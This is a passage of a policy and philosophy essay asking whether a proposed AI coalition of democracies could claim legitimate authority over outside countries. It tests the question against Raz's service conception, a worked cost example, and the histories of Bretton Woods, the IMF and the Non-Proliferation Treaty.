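Christiano (2016), in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, challenges Raz with a story adapted from Bernard Williams. The Nazis ask George, a chemist who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he is worse at the work than the committed Nazi who would otherwise get the job. He must obey orders without question to keep his post, and his presence there slows production. George therefore acts better on his own reasons by obeying, but the Nazis have no right to command him.

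An outsider could be in a much milder version of George's position. Suppose Malaysia served its own people best by enforcing an American chip rule, but only because Washington would otherwise restrict its exports. If that counted as authority, the coalition could acquire a right to rule by threatening people. To justify authority, the gains must come from the rule itself, for instance from fewer dangerous models.

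George's case is therefore a good objection to Raz's test as it stands, but not to every argument that good results can justify authority. Christiano accepts that they can support some authority. One possible way to fix the test is to require that the authority be part of a minimally just system of cooperation, which the Nazis' factory was not.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that doing better by following someone does not make you answerable to them. A client may get richer by following a financial adviser's recommendations, but the adviser can't demand obedience or punish a client who ignores them. Raz replies that an authority can create duties without having a right to demand that people fulfil them. Even if Raz is right, this would not help a coalition that wanted to penalise Malaysia. If the coalition's laboratories were the best in the world at testing models, other governments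 would have a reason to rely on the results.

Christiano also asks why anyone should obey a generally good institution when it seems to be wrong. Lefkowitz answers that our sense of when it is wrong is biased. This is persuasive for safety tests, where a government under pressure from its own companies would probably find fault with the rules that cost them money. It is less persuasive for trade, where the coalition's members also have money at stake. Christiano still finds an "opacity and tenuousness" in authority that rests on results, because people disagree about the expected effects on which it depends.

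### What the coalition would do for outsiders

The main benefit that supporters promise is time, which would be a year or two in the future Anthropic prefers. The company cites its Mythos Preview model as a small example of what a head start allows. In April 2026 it released the model only to selected partners, and the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Beijing would have had the first chance to use it to break into other countries' systems.

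Supporters also say that the coalition would prevent repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish the rest, and Anthropic fears that AI will remove this limit. It cites the facial recognition and communications surveillance that Chinese security agencies use in Xinjiang, and says that China's exports of such technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. If the coalition weakened these tools, people living under autocracies would gain most. That would be a strong reason to favour the policy but would not give the coalition authority over Kenya, because a dissident in Xinjiang can benefit without Kenya having to obey the coalition.

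Protection from misuse is the benefit that most clearly extends to everyone. Anthropic says Chinese labs often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. As of 2025, none of the 13 top Chinese labs had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, refused requests about such weapons far less often than American frontier models did. But Anthropic notes that Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best models closed, which would reduce this danger without any coalition.

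Developing countries may have the most to gain from this protection. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a reply to Amodei, Ryan (2026) points out that many of them have weak cyberdefences and health systems that could not cope with a surge of patients. He concludes that these countries should be central to setting the standards.

### Does racing for the lead add to the danger?

A lead makes the world safer only if companies use it to take more care. A company that holds back a model for six months of testing gives up six months of its lead, but in Anthropic's preferred scenario the lead is still growing in 2028. Several American labs also share the frontier in that scenario, so each would still be competing with the others. Caution therefore depends less on the lead than on rules that make companies use it for safety, such as the mandatory tests that Amodei proposes and Pax Silica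 lacks.

Pursuing a lead may also make the race more dangerous. In a "security dilemma", one state arms for its own protection, its rival sees a threat and arms in response, and both end up less safe. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a version of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), where several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each can go faster by neglecting safety. A team that is far ahead can take precautions and still win, which supports Anthropic's position. But the danger also rises with enmity, or how much each team would hate to see another win. A coalition that set out to "contain and outcompete" its rivals would probably increase both the lead and the enmity, so we can't tell from the model whether the world would be safer.

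Anthropic can fairly reply that China was already competing. China's Made in China 2025 programme and national chip fund began years before the American controls on chips, so the controls did not start the race, though they may have made it more bitter. Anthropic also expects China to cooperate more readily on safety when the United States is far ahead, but gives no example of this happening. Ryan's concern suggests the opposite, since checking for dangerous models requires access to the places where they are built, and a rival that the coalition is trying to contain has little reason to grant it. The evidence does not support a firm judgement, but mandatory tests look likely to reduce the danger, while denying chips could reduce or increase it.

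### One outsider's losses

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cause an outside country a loss of 100, and that without a coalition the chance of one is 10%. The country's expected loss is 10% of 100, or 10. A coalition cuts the chance to 4%, which lowers this loss to 4. But it also denies the country advanced chips and models, and its hospitals, farms and companies lose 8 as a result. The total is now 12, so the country is worse off even though the coalition has more than halved the danger. If the coalition shared enough to reduce the loss from denied access to 3, the total would fall to 7, which is less than the country's expected loss of 10 without a coalition.

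| | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss from catastrophe | Cost of denied access | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | 10% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Coalition that denies access | 4% | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Coalition that shares access | 4% | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The reduction in risk is worth 6 to the outsider, so the outsider gains from the coalition only if it loses less than 6 from being denied access. The coalition largely controls that loss, because its members decide who may buy chips and use models. If the outsider lost 5 from denial, its total loss would be 9. That is below 10 but still not enough, because the test of comparative benefit depends on whether a better arrangement is feasible, and a coalition that shared could reduce the total to 7.

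Members might fairly answer that sharing lets chips leak to rivals, which would raise the risk again. But sharing remains better for the outsider than denial until it pushes the chance of catastrophe to 9%, because 9 plus 3 is 12. It remains better than having no coalition until the chance reaches 7%.

The result also changes with the forecasts. If the coalition cut the chance of catastrophe only to 7%, even sharing would leave the outsider at 10, where it began. If racing raised the chance to 12%, the outsider would lose 15 under the sharing coalition. But a country with weak hospitals might put the cost of a catastrophe at 200. Its expected loss would be 20 without a coalition and 16 with one that denied it access, so it would gain even without access. Someone who feared human extinction might put the cost at 1,000, and the coalition could then impose costs of almost 60 on the outsider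 and still claim to have helped it. If the stakes were high enough, a coalition could use this kind of argument to excuse almost any terms.

Nobody can measure these probabilities, and the coalition would hold most of the evidence, including secret intelligence and tests on models that outsiders cannot use. This is a serious problem on Raz's own account. In a passage Scherz quotes, he says an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects", since people who cannot tell whether an authority is legitimate can only follow it by luck. This condition is a useful protection for outsiders, because a country that cannot tell whether the true figure is 4% or 7% cannot tell whether to welcome the coalition or resist it. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, however, treats the condition as a weakness in the theory.

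Even a guaranteed gain would not settle whether the outsider should obey. If the coalition would cut the risk to 4% whatever Uruguay did, Uruguay could enjoy the protection and ignore the rules. Supporters could argue that fairness requires those who benefit from a joint effort to do their part. Robert Nozick objected that neighbours who take turns entertaining everyone over a loudspeaker cannot oblige a listener to take a turn. Defenders of the fairness principle reply that some goods, unlike music, are indispensable. Safety from engineered epidemics is plausibly one of these, so Uruguay may owe its share of testing, but it would not owe help protecting American chipmakers' market share.

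### Do the benefits arrive?

Some benefits reach outsiders without anyone deciding to share them. Firefox's security fixes protect its users in Lagos as well as in California. Access to AI has spread much less evenly. In January 2026 Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the Global North had used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with about 14% in the Global South, and that the gap had widened slightly since the first half of the year. These estimates are rough because they rely heavily on data from Microsoft's own products. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore had the highest rates, at over 60%. Both are in Pax Silica, but they were rich and well connected before it existed, so their membership does not explain their lead.

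Computing power is even more concentrated. Researchers at the University of Oxford counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI in 2025, and American and Chinese companies ran the great majority of these data centres. Most outsiders therefore depend on a foreign supplier. Many can turn to China, and Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek's models two to four times as much as people in other regions. A good Chinese alternative would reduce what an outsider loses when the coalition shuts it out, but it would also make the coalition less able to protect people by controlling which models they can use.

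The closest precedent for a promise to share is COVAX, a scheme that the World Health Organization and two vaccine partnerships, Gavi and CEPI, set up in 2020 to buy Covid-19 vaccines for rich and poor countries together. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered a little under one billion. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply through separate contracts, and India, whose Serum Institute was to make many of the doses, restricted exports when infections surged there. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose, while rich countries were already giving boosters.

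COVAX delivered nearly two billion doses to 146 countries and territories before it closed at the end of 2023. Gavi credits it with preventing at least 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries. But delivery took about two years longer than planned, and a vaccine does much less good after an infection has spread. The governments that put their own people first were mostly democracies answering to their voters.

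If the coalition likewise delivered only half of the promised relief, the harm from denied access in the example would fall from 8 to 5.5 instead of 3. The outsider's total harm would be 9.5, only slightly less than with no coalition. Amodei's clause on sharing benefits gives no quantities or dates, so a country can't tell from it how much relief to expect.

AI models differ from vaccines in ways that could help or hurt outsiders. Serving a trained model to another user costs far less than training it, though it still takes scarce chips. But a supplier can withdraw a model at any time, whereas a country keeps the vaccine doses it receives. The American order that briefly cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models came the day after Amodei published his essay, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). A foreign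 hospital that relied on one of those models would have had to manage without it until Washington restored access.

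## What does Bretton Woods show?

The United States has written rules for much of the world before, and from a stronger position. In July 1944, delegations from 44 countries met in Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to design a postwar monetary system. They agreed to found the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, and the World Bank, which lends for reconstruction and development. The United States held almost 60% of the world's monetary gold, according to *Bretton Woods Transcripts Discovered* (2013), and many of the other countries expected to need dollars. The IMF now has 191 members, so a dominant country can evidently write rules that almost everyone later accepts. That acceptance is sociological legitimacy, which doesn't settle whether the rules deserved to be accepted.

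### A formula for a ranking already chosen

John Maynard Keynes wrote the British draft, and Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury wrote the American one. Keynes would have let a member draw credit worth a quarter of its quota each year without conditions, until its debt reached half the quota. White wanted members to pay into a common fund that could set conditions on its loans. They disagreed largely because Britain expected to borrow and America expected to lend. In April 1944 the two sides published a joint statement that mostly followed White.

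Raymond Mikesell, an economist on White's staff, recalls in his memoir *The Bretton Woods Debates* (1994) that the Americans, British and Canadians largely imposed this text on the other delegations. The conference committees had "a facade of democratic procedure", but American technicians ran the drafting and kept out amendments that conflicted with the statement. Foreign officials had more influence earlier, in the talks of 1943. White's first draft required three-quarters of the votes to change any member's exchange rate, and the United States expected to hold more than a quarter, which would have given it a veto. The others objected, and White had to back down.

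The hardest fight was over quotas. A member's quota determined how much it paid in, how much it could normally borrow and how many votes it had. In April 1943 White asked Mikesell for a formula that would produce a ranking the president and the secretary of state had already approved. Mikesell took four days and dozens of trials to find one. His formula added 2% of a country's national income, 5% of its gold and dollars, 10% of its average imports and 10% of the largest swing in its exports, then raised the total for countries that exported a large share of their income.

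| Quotas in millions of dollars | What White asked for | What the formula gave | What the quota committee reported in 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 2,900 | 2,900 | 2,750 |
| United Kingdom | About half the US quota | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Soviet Union | Just under the UK | 763 | 1,200 |
| China | Somewhat less than the Soviet Union | 350 | 550 |
| France | No preference | 700 to 800 | 450 |

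Few countries had official income statistics, and Mikesell admits to taking some freedom with the estimates. The $12 billion figure for China's income was a guess, and 2% of it accounted for $240 million of China's $350 million quota. Even so, the formula put France well above China, so officials raised China's figure by hand and cut France's.

At the conference, more than half the delegates on the quota committee objected to their countries' quotas, and several asked how the Treasury had calculated them. White had told Mikesell not to reveal the formula, so Mikesell gave a rambling twenty-minute talk about the factors involved. The Canadian delegate, who had promised the Americans his support, then moved to accept the list. Pierre Mendès France, who led the French delegation, later demanded to know how France could rank below China. He flew into a rage when he heard that Roosevelt had promised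 China fourth place. Australia, France, India and Iran formally recorded reservations.

This was an avoidable failure of throughput, the quality of the process between input and decision. Mikesell thinks that publishing the formula would have brought in better data and avoided much of the mistrust. An AI coalition could repeat the mistake by deciding which foreign labs it wanted to cover and then choosing a compute threshold that covered them. Outsiders could detect this only if they saw how the coalition chose the threshold.

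### What the other delegations changed

Historians have often treated the conference as an Anglo-American affair. Benn Steil, writing for PBS, says that every delegation except the Soviet and the British accepted the American concept with only modest grumbling. Eric Helleiner (2015), in *India and the Neglected Development Dimensions of Bretton Woods*, argues that this view leaves out most of the participants. Latin American countries sent 19 of the 44 delegations, and their financial dealings with Washington since the late 1930s had shaped American thinking. China drew up its own plan in 1943 and sent the second-largest delegation, more than twice the size of Britain's.

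India was still a British colony, but its government consulted chambers of commerce and provincial governments on the draft plans, more widely than most independent countries did. Indians wanted the IMF's charter to commit it to helping poor countries develop. At one meeting, Jamnadas Mehta asked why nobody had consulted Indian experts while the plans were being written, and why India could only comment on others' proposals.

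At Bretton Woods the Indian delegates proposed that the Fund assist "economically underdeveloped countries". American officials feared that this would blur the line between the Fund and the Bank, and Brazil, the Netherlands and South Africa shared the worry. After several drafts, the conference settled on the phrase "the development of the productive resources of all member countries". Someone, presumably India, voted against it. Colombia's delegate supported the final wording and read it as recognising poor countries' right to industrialise.

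Helleiner has good evidence that poorer countries took part seriously and that their ideas were considered. The evidence that they could overrule the United States is much weaker. White already favoured development lending and some protection for new industries, so India and China had less persuading to do on those points. India lost when it wanted something Washington or London opposed, such as the Fund's help in recovering Britain's wartime debt to it, though its quota did rise by $100 million. Delegations could thus improve the text and bargain for slightly better terms, much as outsiders could if an AI coalition consulted them.

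Consent was also uneven. Mikesell doubts that the British Parliament would have ratified the agreement without an American loan, and the $3.75 billion loan of 1945 carried stricter currency obligations than the Fund's charter. Within a year of the loan taking effect, Britain had to let countries that earned pounds exchange them for dollars. It began doing so in July 1947 but stopped after five weeks because its dollars were running out.

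The Soviet Union signed the conference's final act but never ratified the agreement. The Americans had tried hard to bring it in, offering it the third-largest quota and raising their own contribution to the World Bank partly so that Moscow could pay less. Soviet delegates treated figures on their gold reserves as military secrets and resisted reporting them. Mikesell attributes the refusal to join to Stalin's general turn away from the West, which a better quota formula would not have changed. By staying out, the Soviet Union gave up access to loans and a vote, but it also had no obligations to the Fund.

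### One country's veto

Every IMF member has the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for each 100,000 SDRs of its quota. The SDR is the Fund's unit of account, worth a little more than a US dollar. According to *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (Yaregal, 2026), Ethiopia has a quota of 300.7 million SDRs and 4,459 votes. The quota accounts for 3,007 of those votes, so about 1,452 must be basic votes. Because of these basic votes, Ethiopia has 0.09% of all votes but only 0.06% of all quotas.

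The United States gets the same 1,452 votes, but they add little to its total. The IMF's *Appendix IV. Executive Directors and voting power* (2017) lists 831,406 American votes, or 16.53% of all votes, and the share is still about 16.5%. The United States has about 186 times as many votes as Ethiopia, with less than three times as many people.

Most decisions, including those on loans, need only a majority of the votes cast. Changes to quotas or to the charter need 85% of all votes. Since the other 190 members together hold about 83.5%, none of these changes can pass without the United States. The EU's members or the developing countries could also block them by voting together, but no other country can do so alone. The threshold was once 80%, but as the American share fell towards 20%, members raised it to 85%, which preserved the veto. The Congressional Research Service's *China’s Role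 in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) notes that Washington chose to let its share fall so that new countries could join, while keeping its veto over major decisions.

Basic votes have done less for small countries than Harry Dexter White intended. The IMF's *The Messy Legacy of Harry Dexter White* (2024) reports that he insisted the many small, mostly poor members should have at least 10% of the votes, and describes their share since then as "eviscerated". The original charter gave each country 250 basic votes. With 44 members and quotas of $8.8 billion, basic votes would have made up about 11% of the total. Quotas then grew while the 250 stayed fixed, so the share fell to around 2%. A reform agreed in 2008 tripled basic votes and fixed them at about 5.5% of the total.

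### Reform at the leader's pace

The founders justified unequal votes by unequal economic weight, so vote shares should change as members' economic weight changes. China produced 3.6% of the world's output in 2000 and 17.7% in 2024, the Congressional Research Service reports, but it has only about 6% of the IMF's votes. Members agreed in 2010 to double quotas and shift about six percentage points of them towards large emerging economies, which gave China the third-largest quota. The US Congress did not approve this until December 2015, and it took effect in January 2016. Quotas have not been realigned since. The next review ended in 2020 without a realignment, and *The Tragedy of International Organizations in a World Order in Turmoil* blames American opposition, which it says was largely motivated by a wish to limit China's influence.

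In October 2023 IMF members agreed to give sub-Saharan Africa a third chair on the executive board, as TRENDS MENA's *IMF agrees on rise in funding, extra Africa board seat* reported, and the new director started in November 2024. African countries now have another director on the board that approves the Fund's loans, but the change gave them no more votes.

Two months after that agreement, in December 2023, governors approved a 50% increase in every quota, which would leave the shares unchanged. The increase takes effect only when members holding 85% of quotas consent, according to the IMF (2025), so the United States, with about 17%, can block it. The Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026) reported that Congress had still not approved the money, and that the next review, which is supposed to redistribute votes, could not conclude until it did. In May the IMF's *Extension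 of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) moved the deadline again, to 15 November.

Ministers have since scaled back their plans for that next review. The Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC Chair's Statement Analysis Annual Meetings 2024* (2024) reports that in October 2024 they promised possible approaches to realignment by June 2025. By the following April they were promising only general principles, due in 2026. Under the principles the IMF (2026) published, quotas should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, but no review should change any country's share excessively. Members have agreed to write a new formula. In October China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, asked for a timetable, according to TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that the US Treasury considered the Fund's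 resources sufficient that month.

Emerging and developing economies now produce 60% of world output but hold 40% of IMF votes, according to Boston University's *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*. This is a failure of what Buchanan and Keohane call institutional integrity, because the IMF does not follow its own reason for weighting votes. The conflict over reform also isn't only between rich and poor countries, since any voting share China gains must come from other members. A new formula could raise Ethiopia's share, according to The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026), while the G-24, a group of developing countries, wants protection for small members.

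An AI coalition that allocated votes by compute would face the same difficulty sooner. Founders would start with a large share of the votes, and a country that later built many data centres would have to ask them to give some up.

### What the Fund delivered

The early results look good. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, output per person worldwide grew by almost 3% a year from 1950 to 1973, faster than in any earlier period he measured, and banking crises were rare. Africa's output per person grew too, though about half as fast as Western Europe's. It is doubtful how much credit the Fund deserves. Mikesell says it could not fully operate until Europe had recovered with the help of the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that began in 1948. In 1950 European countries built a separate system for settling payments with one another, and the Fund chose to play no part.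 The Fund's rules against discriminatory currency practices may have helped more than its loans did.

The results were much worse for borrowers in the 1980s and 1990s. Mexico announced in August 1982 that it could not pay its foreign debts, and other Latin American countries soon followed. The Fund lent on condition that they cut spending and devalued their currencies, and increasingly that they privatised state companies and opened their markets. Latin America's income per person was lower in 1990 than in 1980. During the Asian crisis of 1997 and 1998, Indonesia's agreement with the Fund required it to end a clove monopoly run by President Suharto's son. Indonesia's economy shrank by about 13% in 1998. In 2003 the Fund's own evaluation office concluded that a crisis should not be used to force through reforms that were not needed to resolve it.

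The loans did not necessarily cause these losses, since countries turn to the Fund when they are already in trouble. Malaysia, a rough comparison, refused to borrow from the Fund and restricted capital outflows in September 1998. It recovered about as well as its neighbours that had borrowed, though economists still dispute whether the restrictions helped or the panic was already over. Malaysia's recovery is at least some evidence that a feasible alternative existed.

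Every borrower signed the Fund's conditions, but a finance minister whose reserves would run out in a week resembled Christiano's drowning swimmer, who will agree to any price for a rescue. The Fund could impose conditions because it could refuse loans, a power White insisted on in 1943 over Keynes's objections. Mikesell says the wording on this power was ambiguous in the joint statement and remained so in the charter. Decades later, that ambiguity had given the Fund a say in who could trade cloves. By then, the countries with the most votes had stopped borrowing, so they made decisions whose burdens fell on others. The Congressional Research Service also cites studies in which American allies tended to get better terms.

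Dissatisfied countries eventually founded their own lenders. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa created the New Development Bank in 2014, with equal shares for the five founders and no veto. China led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which opened in January 2016, ten days before the IMF reform took effect. Britain, Germany and Australia joined it despite American objections. According to the Congressional Research Service, many observers saw China's frustration with its share of the votes at the older institutions as one motive for creating the AIIB.

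China holds 26.4% of the votes in the AIIB, and since the most important decisions need 75%, it has the kind of veto that it resents the United States having at the IMF. In 2023 the bank's Canadian communications director resigned, alleging that the Communist Party dominated it, and Canada suspended its participation. By the input standard, the AIIB is therefore no better than the IMF for a small borrower. It is still useful to such a country because having a second lender makes it easier to refuse the first. But the AIIB does not do the IMF's work, and even the emergency pool that the New Development Bank's five founders also set up originally let a member draw only 30% of its limit without an IMF programme.

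### A leader that ties its own hands

In *After Victory* (2001), G. John Ikenberry, who co-wrote the proposal for a Concert of Democracies, argues that weaker states accepted American leadership as part of a bargain. A country that wins a great war can dominate the others, leave them to themselves, or strike a bargain in which it limits its own power by working through rules and joint institutions, and the weaker states agree to take part. The weaker states get some protection from being bullied or abandoned. The leader spends less on coercion and locks in rules it likes, which may outlast its lead. Ikenberry thinks democracies can more credibly promise to limit their power, because foreigners can watch their decisions take shape and lobby to change them.

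The argument fits Amodei's plan well because it gives a coalition a selfish reason to restrain itself while it is ahead. But the political scientist Randall Schweller, reviewing the book in 2001, doubted that institutions restrain a dominant state when its major interests are at stake. He thought a shared fear of the Soviet Union explained much of the cooperation.

The best test of Bretton Woods came in 1971. Other countries had tied their currencies to the dollar, and the United States had promised that foreign governments could exchange their dollars for its gold at $35 an ounce. The promise bound the United States because any foreign central bank could enforce it by asking for gold, as France repeatedly did in the 1960s. By 1971, foreigners held far more dollars than the gold could cover. On 15 August, President Richard Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold and added a 10% surcharge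 on imports, without consulting the International Monetary Fund or America's allies. The Treasury secretary, John Connally, told European officials that the dollar was "our currency, but it's your problem". The United States kept the surcharge until December, when the other countries agreed to raise the value of their currencies against the dollar. The Fund could not penalise its largest member, and in 1978 its members changed the charter to allow the floating exchange rates that had followed.

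The promise Nixon broke may have been impossible to keep. The economist Robert Triffin had warned in 1960 that the world could get enough dollars only if the United States kept paying out more than it took in, which would eventually destroy confidence that dollars could be exchanged for gold. This excuses ending the exchange better than it excuses the surcharge, which used other countries' dependence on the American market to dictate terms. Ikenberry can also reply that no major member, including the United States, left the Fund. The institution survived, but the United States abandoned the commitment that most restrained it once that commitment became expensive.

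For a quarter of a century, though, foreign governments could exchange dollars for gold without asking America's permission. Amodei's plan gives outsiders no comparable right, and partner governments had none to use when Washington cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The IMF's rules bound only its members. Switzerland stayed out until 1992 and became one of the richest countries in the world. The United States and its allies tried to hold the Soviet bloc back through a separate body, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which from 1949 until 1994 listed goods that members would not sell to communist countries. Few people asked whether the committee was legitimate to the countries it targeted, since everyone understood it as part of the Cold War. Amodei's coalition would combine the two roles, offering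 benefits to members and denying technology to rivals. An AI coalition that wants the Fund's reputation would also have to justify denying technology to its rivals.

The 1944 planners invited the Soviet Union, their likeliest rival, and gave it a large vote, whereas Amodei would admit China only after it changed how it governs. The planners had an easier task because the United States and the Soviet Union were fighting on the same side. Most of Africa and much of Asia had no delegation and were still under colonial rule, which an AI coalition could not use as an excuse for leaving them out.

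America's economic dominance lasted for decades, while the lead in AI models is a matter of months. By Ikenberry's logic, a short lead gives the leader more reason to settle the rules quickly, while it still has something valuable to offer. But outsiders can also see that the lead is short, and they might hold out for better terms than the countries of 1944 could, unless the coalition's control of chips lasts longer than its lead in models.

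The US government also owned the gold it promised to exchange, so in 1944 no firm could raise its price or withdraw it from sale. Private companies own the AI models, so a government that promised a Kenyan hospital access to one would have to bind companies like Anthropic and Google as well as itself.

Monetary rules leave time for correction because exchange rates are public and a bad rate can be changed. Other countries could see the dollar weakening for a decade before 1971. But nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a coalition has a stronger case than White had for setting some safety rules before everyone agrees to them. The case for setting members' votes at the same time is much weaker, because the IMF has spent more than eighty years trying to adjust the shares that Mikesell worked out in four days.

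## What does the Non-Proliferation Treaty show?

Bretton Woods set rules for money, but an AI coalition would also try to stop a dangerous technology from spreading. The main precedent for that is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), in force since 1970. It allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and commits every other member never to acquire them. About 190 states have joined, which is far more consent than a new AI coalition could expect, but many of them still think the treaty is unfair.

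### The bargain

Article I bars the states with nuclear weapons from transferring them to anyone or helping another state make them. Article II bars the other members from making or acquiring them, or seeking help in making them. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons.

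Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, check all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. Inspectors compare a country's records with what they find, to make sure that the country has not diverted uranium or plutonium to a bomb. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. They accept some inspections voluntarily, but these cover only a tiny fraction of their facilities, according to Tannenwald's *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*.

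In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to help others develop it if they can. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline. Under Article X, a member can leave without anyone's approval by giving the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and stating which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

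Changing the treaty is much harder. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs a majority of all members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member on the IAEA's board. Any of the five can therefore block a change to its privileges, much as the United States can at the International Monetary Fund. But an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, so a majority cannot impose new duties on a state that objects.

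The United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, wrote most of the text together. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva that included eight non-aligned countries. Those drafts had no time limit and mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. States without nuclear weapons then won Article VI, a fuller Article IV and an initial term of 25 years. They changed this treaty more than the weaker delegations changed the plans at Bretton Woods, but their gains are hard to enforce. The IAEA checks that states are not building bombs, but Tannenwald notes that no institution monitors disarmament and that the nuclear powers reject proposals to create one.

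### How the treaty became permanent

The treaty's initial 25-year term ended in 1995. Article X let a majority of members decide for all of them whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Fixed periods would have given states without nuclear weapons regular leverage, because they could have threatened not to renew the treaty if the five nuclear-weapon states did too little to disarm.

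Most members at first opposed extending the treaty indefinitely, according to *Networked Nonproliferation*, Onderco's history based on interviews and declassified documents. South Africa, which had built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them, had suggested repeated 25-year terms. The United States campaigned hard for a permanent treaty. American diplomats made thousands of formal approaches to other governments, and the State Department arranged flights and prepaid hotel rooms so that delegates from Pacific islands could come to New York and vote. Canada collected signatures supporting indefinite extension, and by the third week of the conference it had at least 90, more than half of the members, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. The institute also says South Africa gave up its own plan after failing to unite the non-aligned countries, and under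 pressure from Western governments.

Opponents of indefinite extension still got concessions. South Africa proposed a set of disarmament principles to accompany the extension. Arab states would not let the extension pass without a vote while Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, stayed outside the treaty. They settled for a resolution calling on every state in the Middle East to join. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, wanted a unanimous or nearly unanimous decision (Selezneva, 2025). On 11 May 1995 the conference declared that a majority favoured indefinite extension and adopted it without a vote, so states outside that majority did not have to vote for it.

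Historians disagree about how much of this was due to American power. *A subtle call to greatness* argues that the United States outmanoeuvred a large majority of the world's states. Onderco replies, in effect, that even a superpower could not have managed it by coercion or persuasion alone, and gives much of the credit to a network of other countries. On either account, the consent standard was roughly met, because each state had agreed when it joined that a majority could decide this question for everyone, and a state that disliked the result could leave. Whether the bargain was fair depends more on what the opponents received.

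| What the 1995 conference adopted | What happened next |
|---|---|
| A treaty banning all nuclear tests, to be ready by 1996 | Negotiators finished it in 1996, but it has never taken effect, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it |
| Early negotiations on a ban on producing uranium and plutonium for weapons | No treaty |
| Determined efforts to reduce nuclear arsenals | The United States and Russia made large cuts, but the last treaty limiting their arsenals expired in February 2026 |
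| A call for all Middle Eastern states to join the NPT and for a regional zone free of weapons of mass destruction | Israel has not joined, and there is no zone |

The nuclear powers got the extension at once, while the states without nuclear weapons got promises about the future. Some members later argued that the extension depended on those promises, but the nuclear powers and their allies prefer to treat each decision as independent. The treaty contains no procedure for undoing the extension if the promises are not kept. By agreeing to the extension, the states without nuclear weapons gave up the one recurring decision for which the five nuclear powers needed their votes.

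The founders of an AI coalition could learn from this to get outsiders to accept permanent rules early. Outsiders would do better to insist that the rules expire unless they agree to renew them, at least until the coalition has delivered what it promised.

### India's refusal

Of the UN members that existed when the treaty opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. The treaty meets the consent standard in this respect, since India broke no commitment under it by testing nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. France and China, two of the five states that the rules favoured, did not join until 1992. China had denounced the treaty and stayed out for decades, but it could always have joined as a nuclear power. Amodei's coalition offers China no comparable position.

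India took part in the Geneva talks but rejected the treaty. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, explained why in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (*Foreign Affairs*, 1998), published after India had tested five more devices. He argued that if the five recognized nuclear powers need the weapons for their security, other countries may need them too, and that if the weapons are too dangerous for anyone to hold, everyone should give them up. The treaty follows neither principle, because it divides countries by whether they had tested before 1967. India also feared China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later, and no nuclear power had promised to defend India. In 1988 India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, had offered the UN an alternative, a plan to eliminate all nuclear weapons by 2010.

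The best reply to India's objection is that the treaty's cutoff date need not reflect merit. Each new nuclear state adds to the danger, so a rule against further spread has to start somewhere, and it will always favour the states that already have weapons. Such a rule can be worth having even for the states it disadvantages. But this reply justifies the inequality only as a temporary way to stop a bad situation from getting worse. Tannenwald argues that states can accept unequal rules if the inequality has a principled basis, which in this case was the promise to disarm. On that view, India's objection grew stronger with each decade in which the five recognised nuclear states kept their weapons. India has weakened its objection a little by seeking acceptance as a responsible nuclear power more energetically than it has sought abolition.

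*Haves and Have Nots*, a sceptical study from the Hudson Institute, observes that countries seldom argue in moral terms about unequal access to military technologies other than nuclear weapons. One explanation is that no treaty forbids most countries from building aircraft carriers, for example. States that lag in a technology may envy the leaders, but they have a different grievance when the leaders write a rule against catching up. An American lead in AI would therefore not by itself cause the kind of resentment that the NPT causes, but a rule that kept everyone else behind probably would.

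### The club that controls nuclear exports

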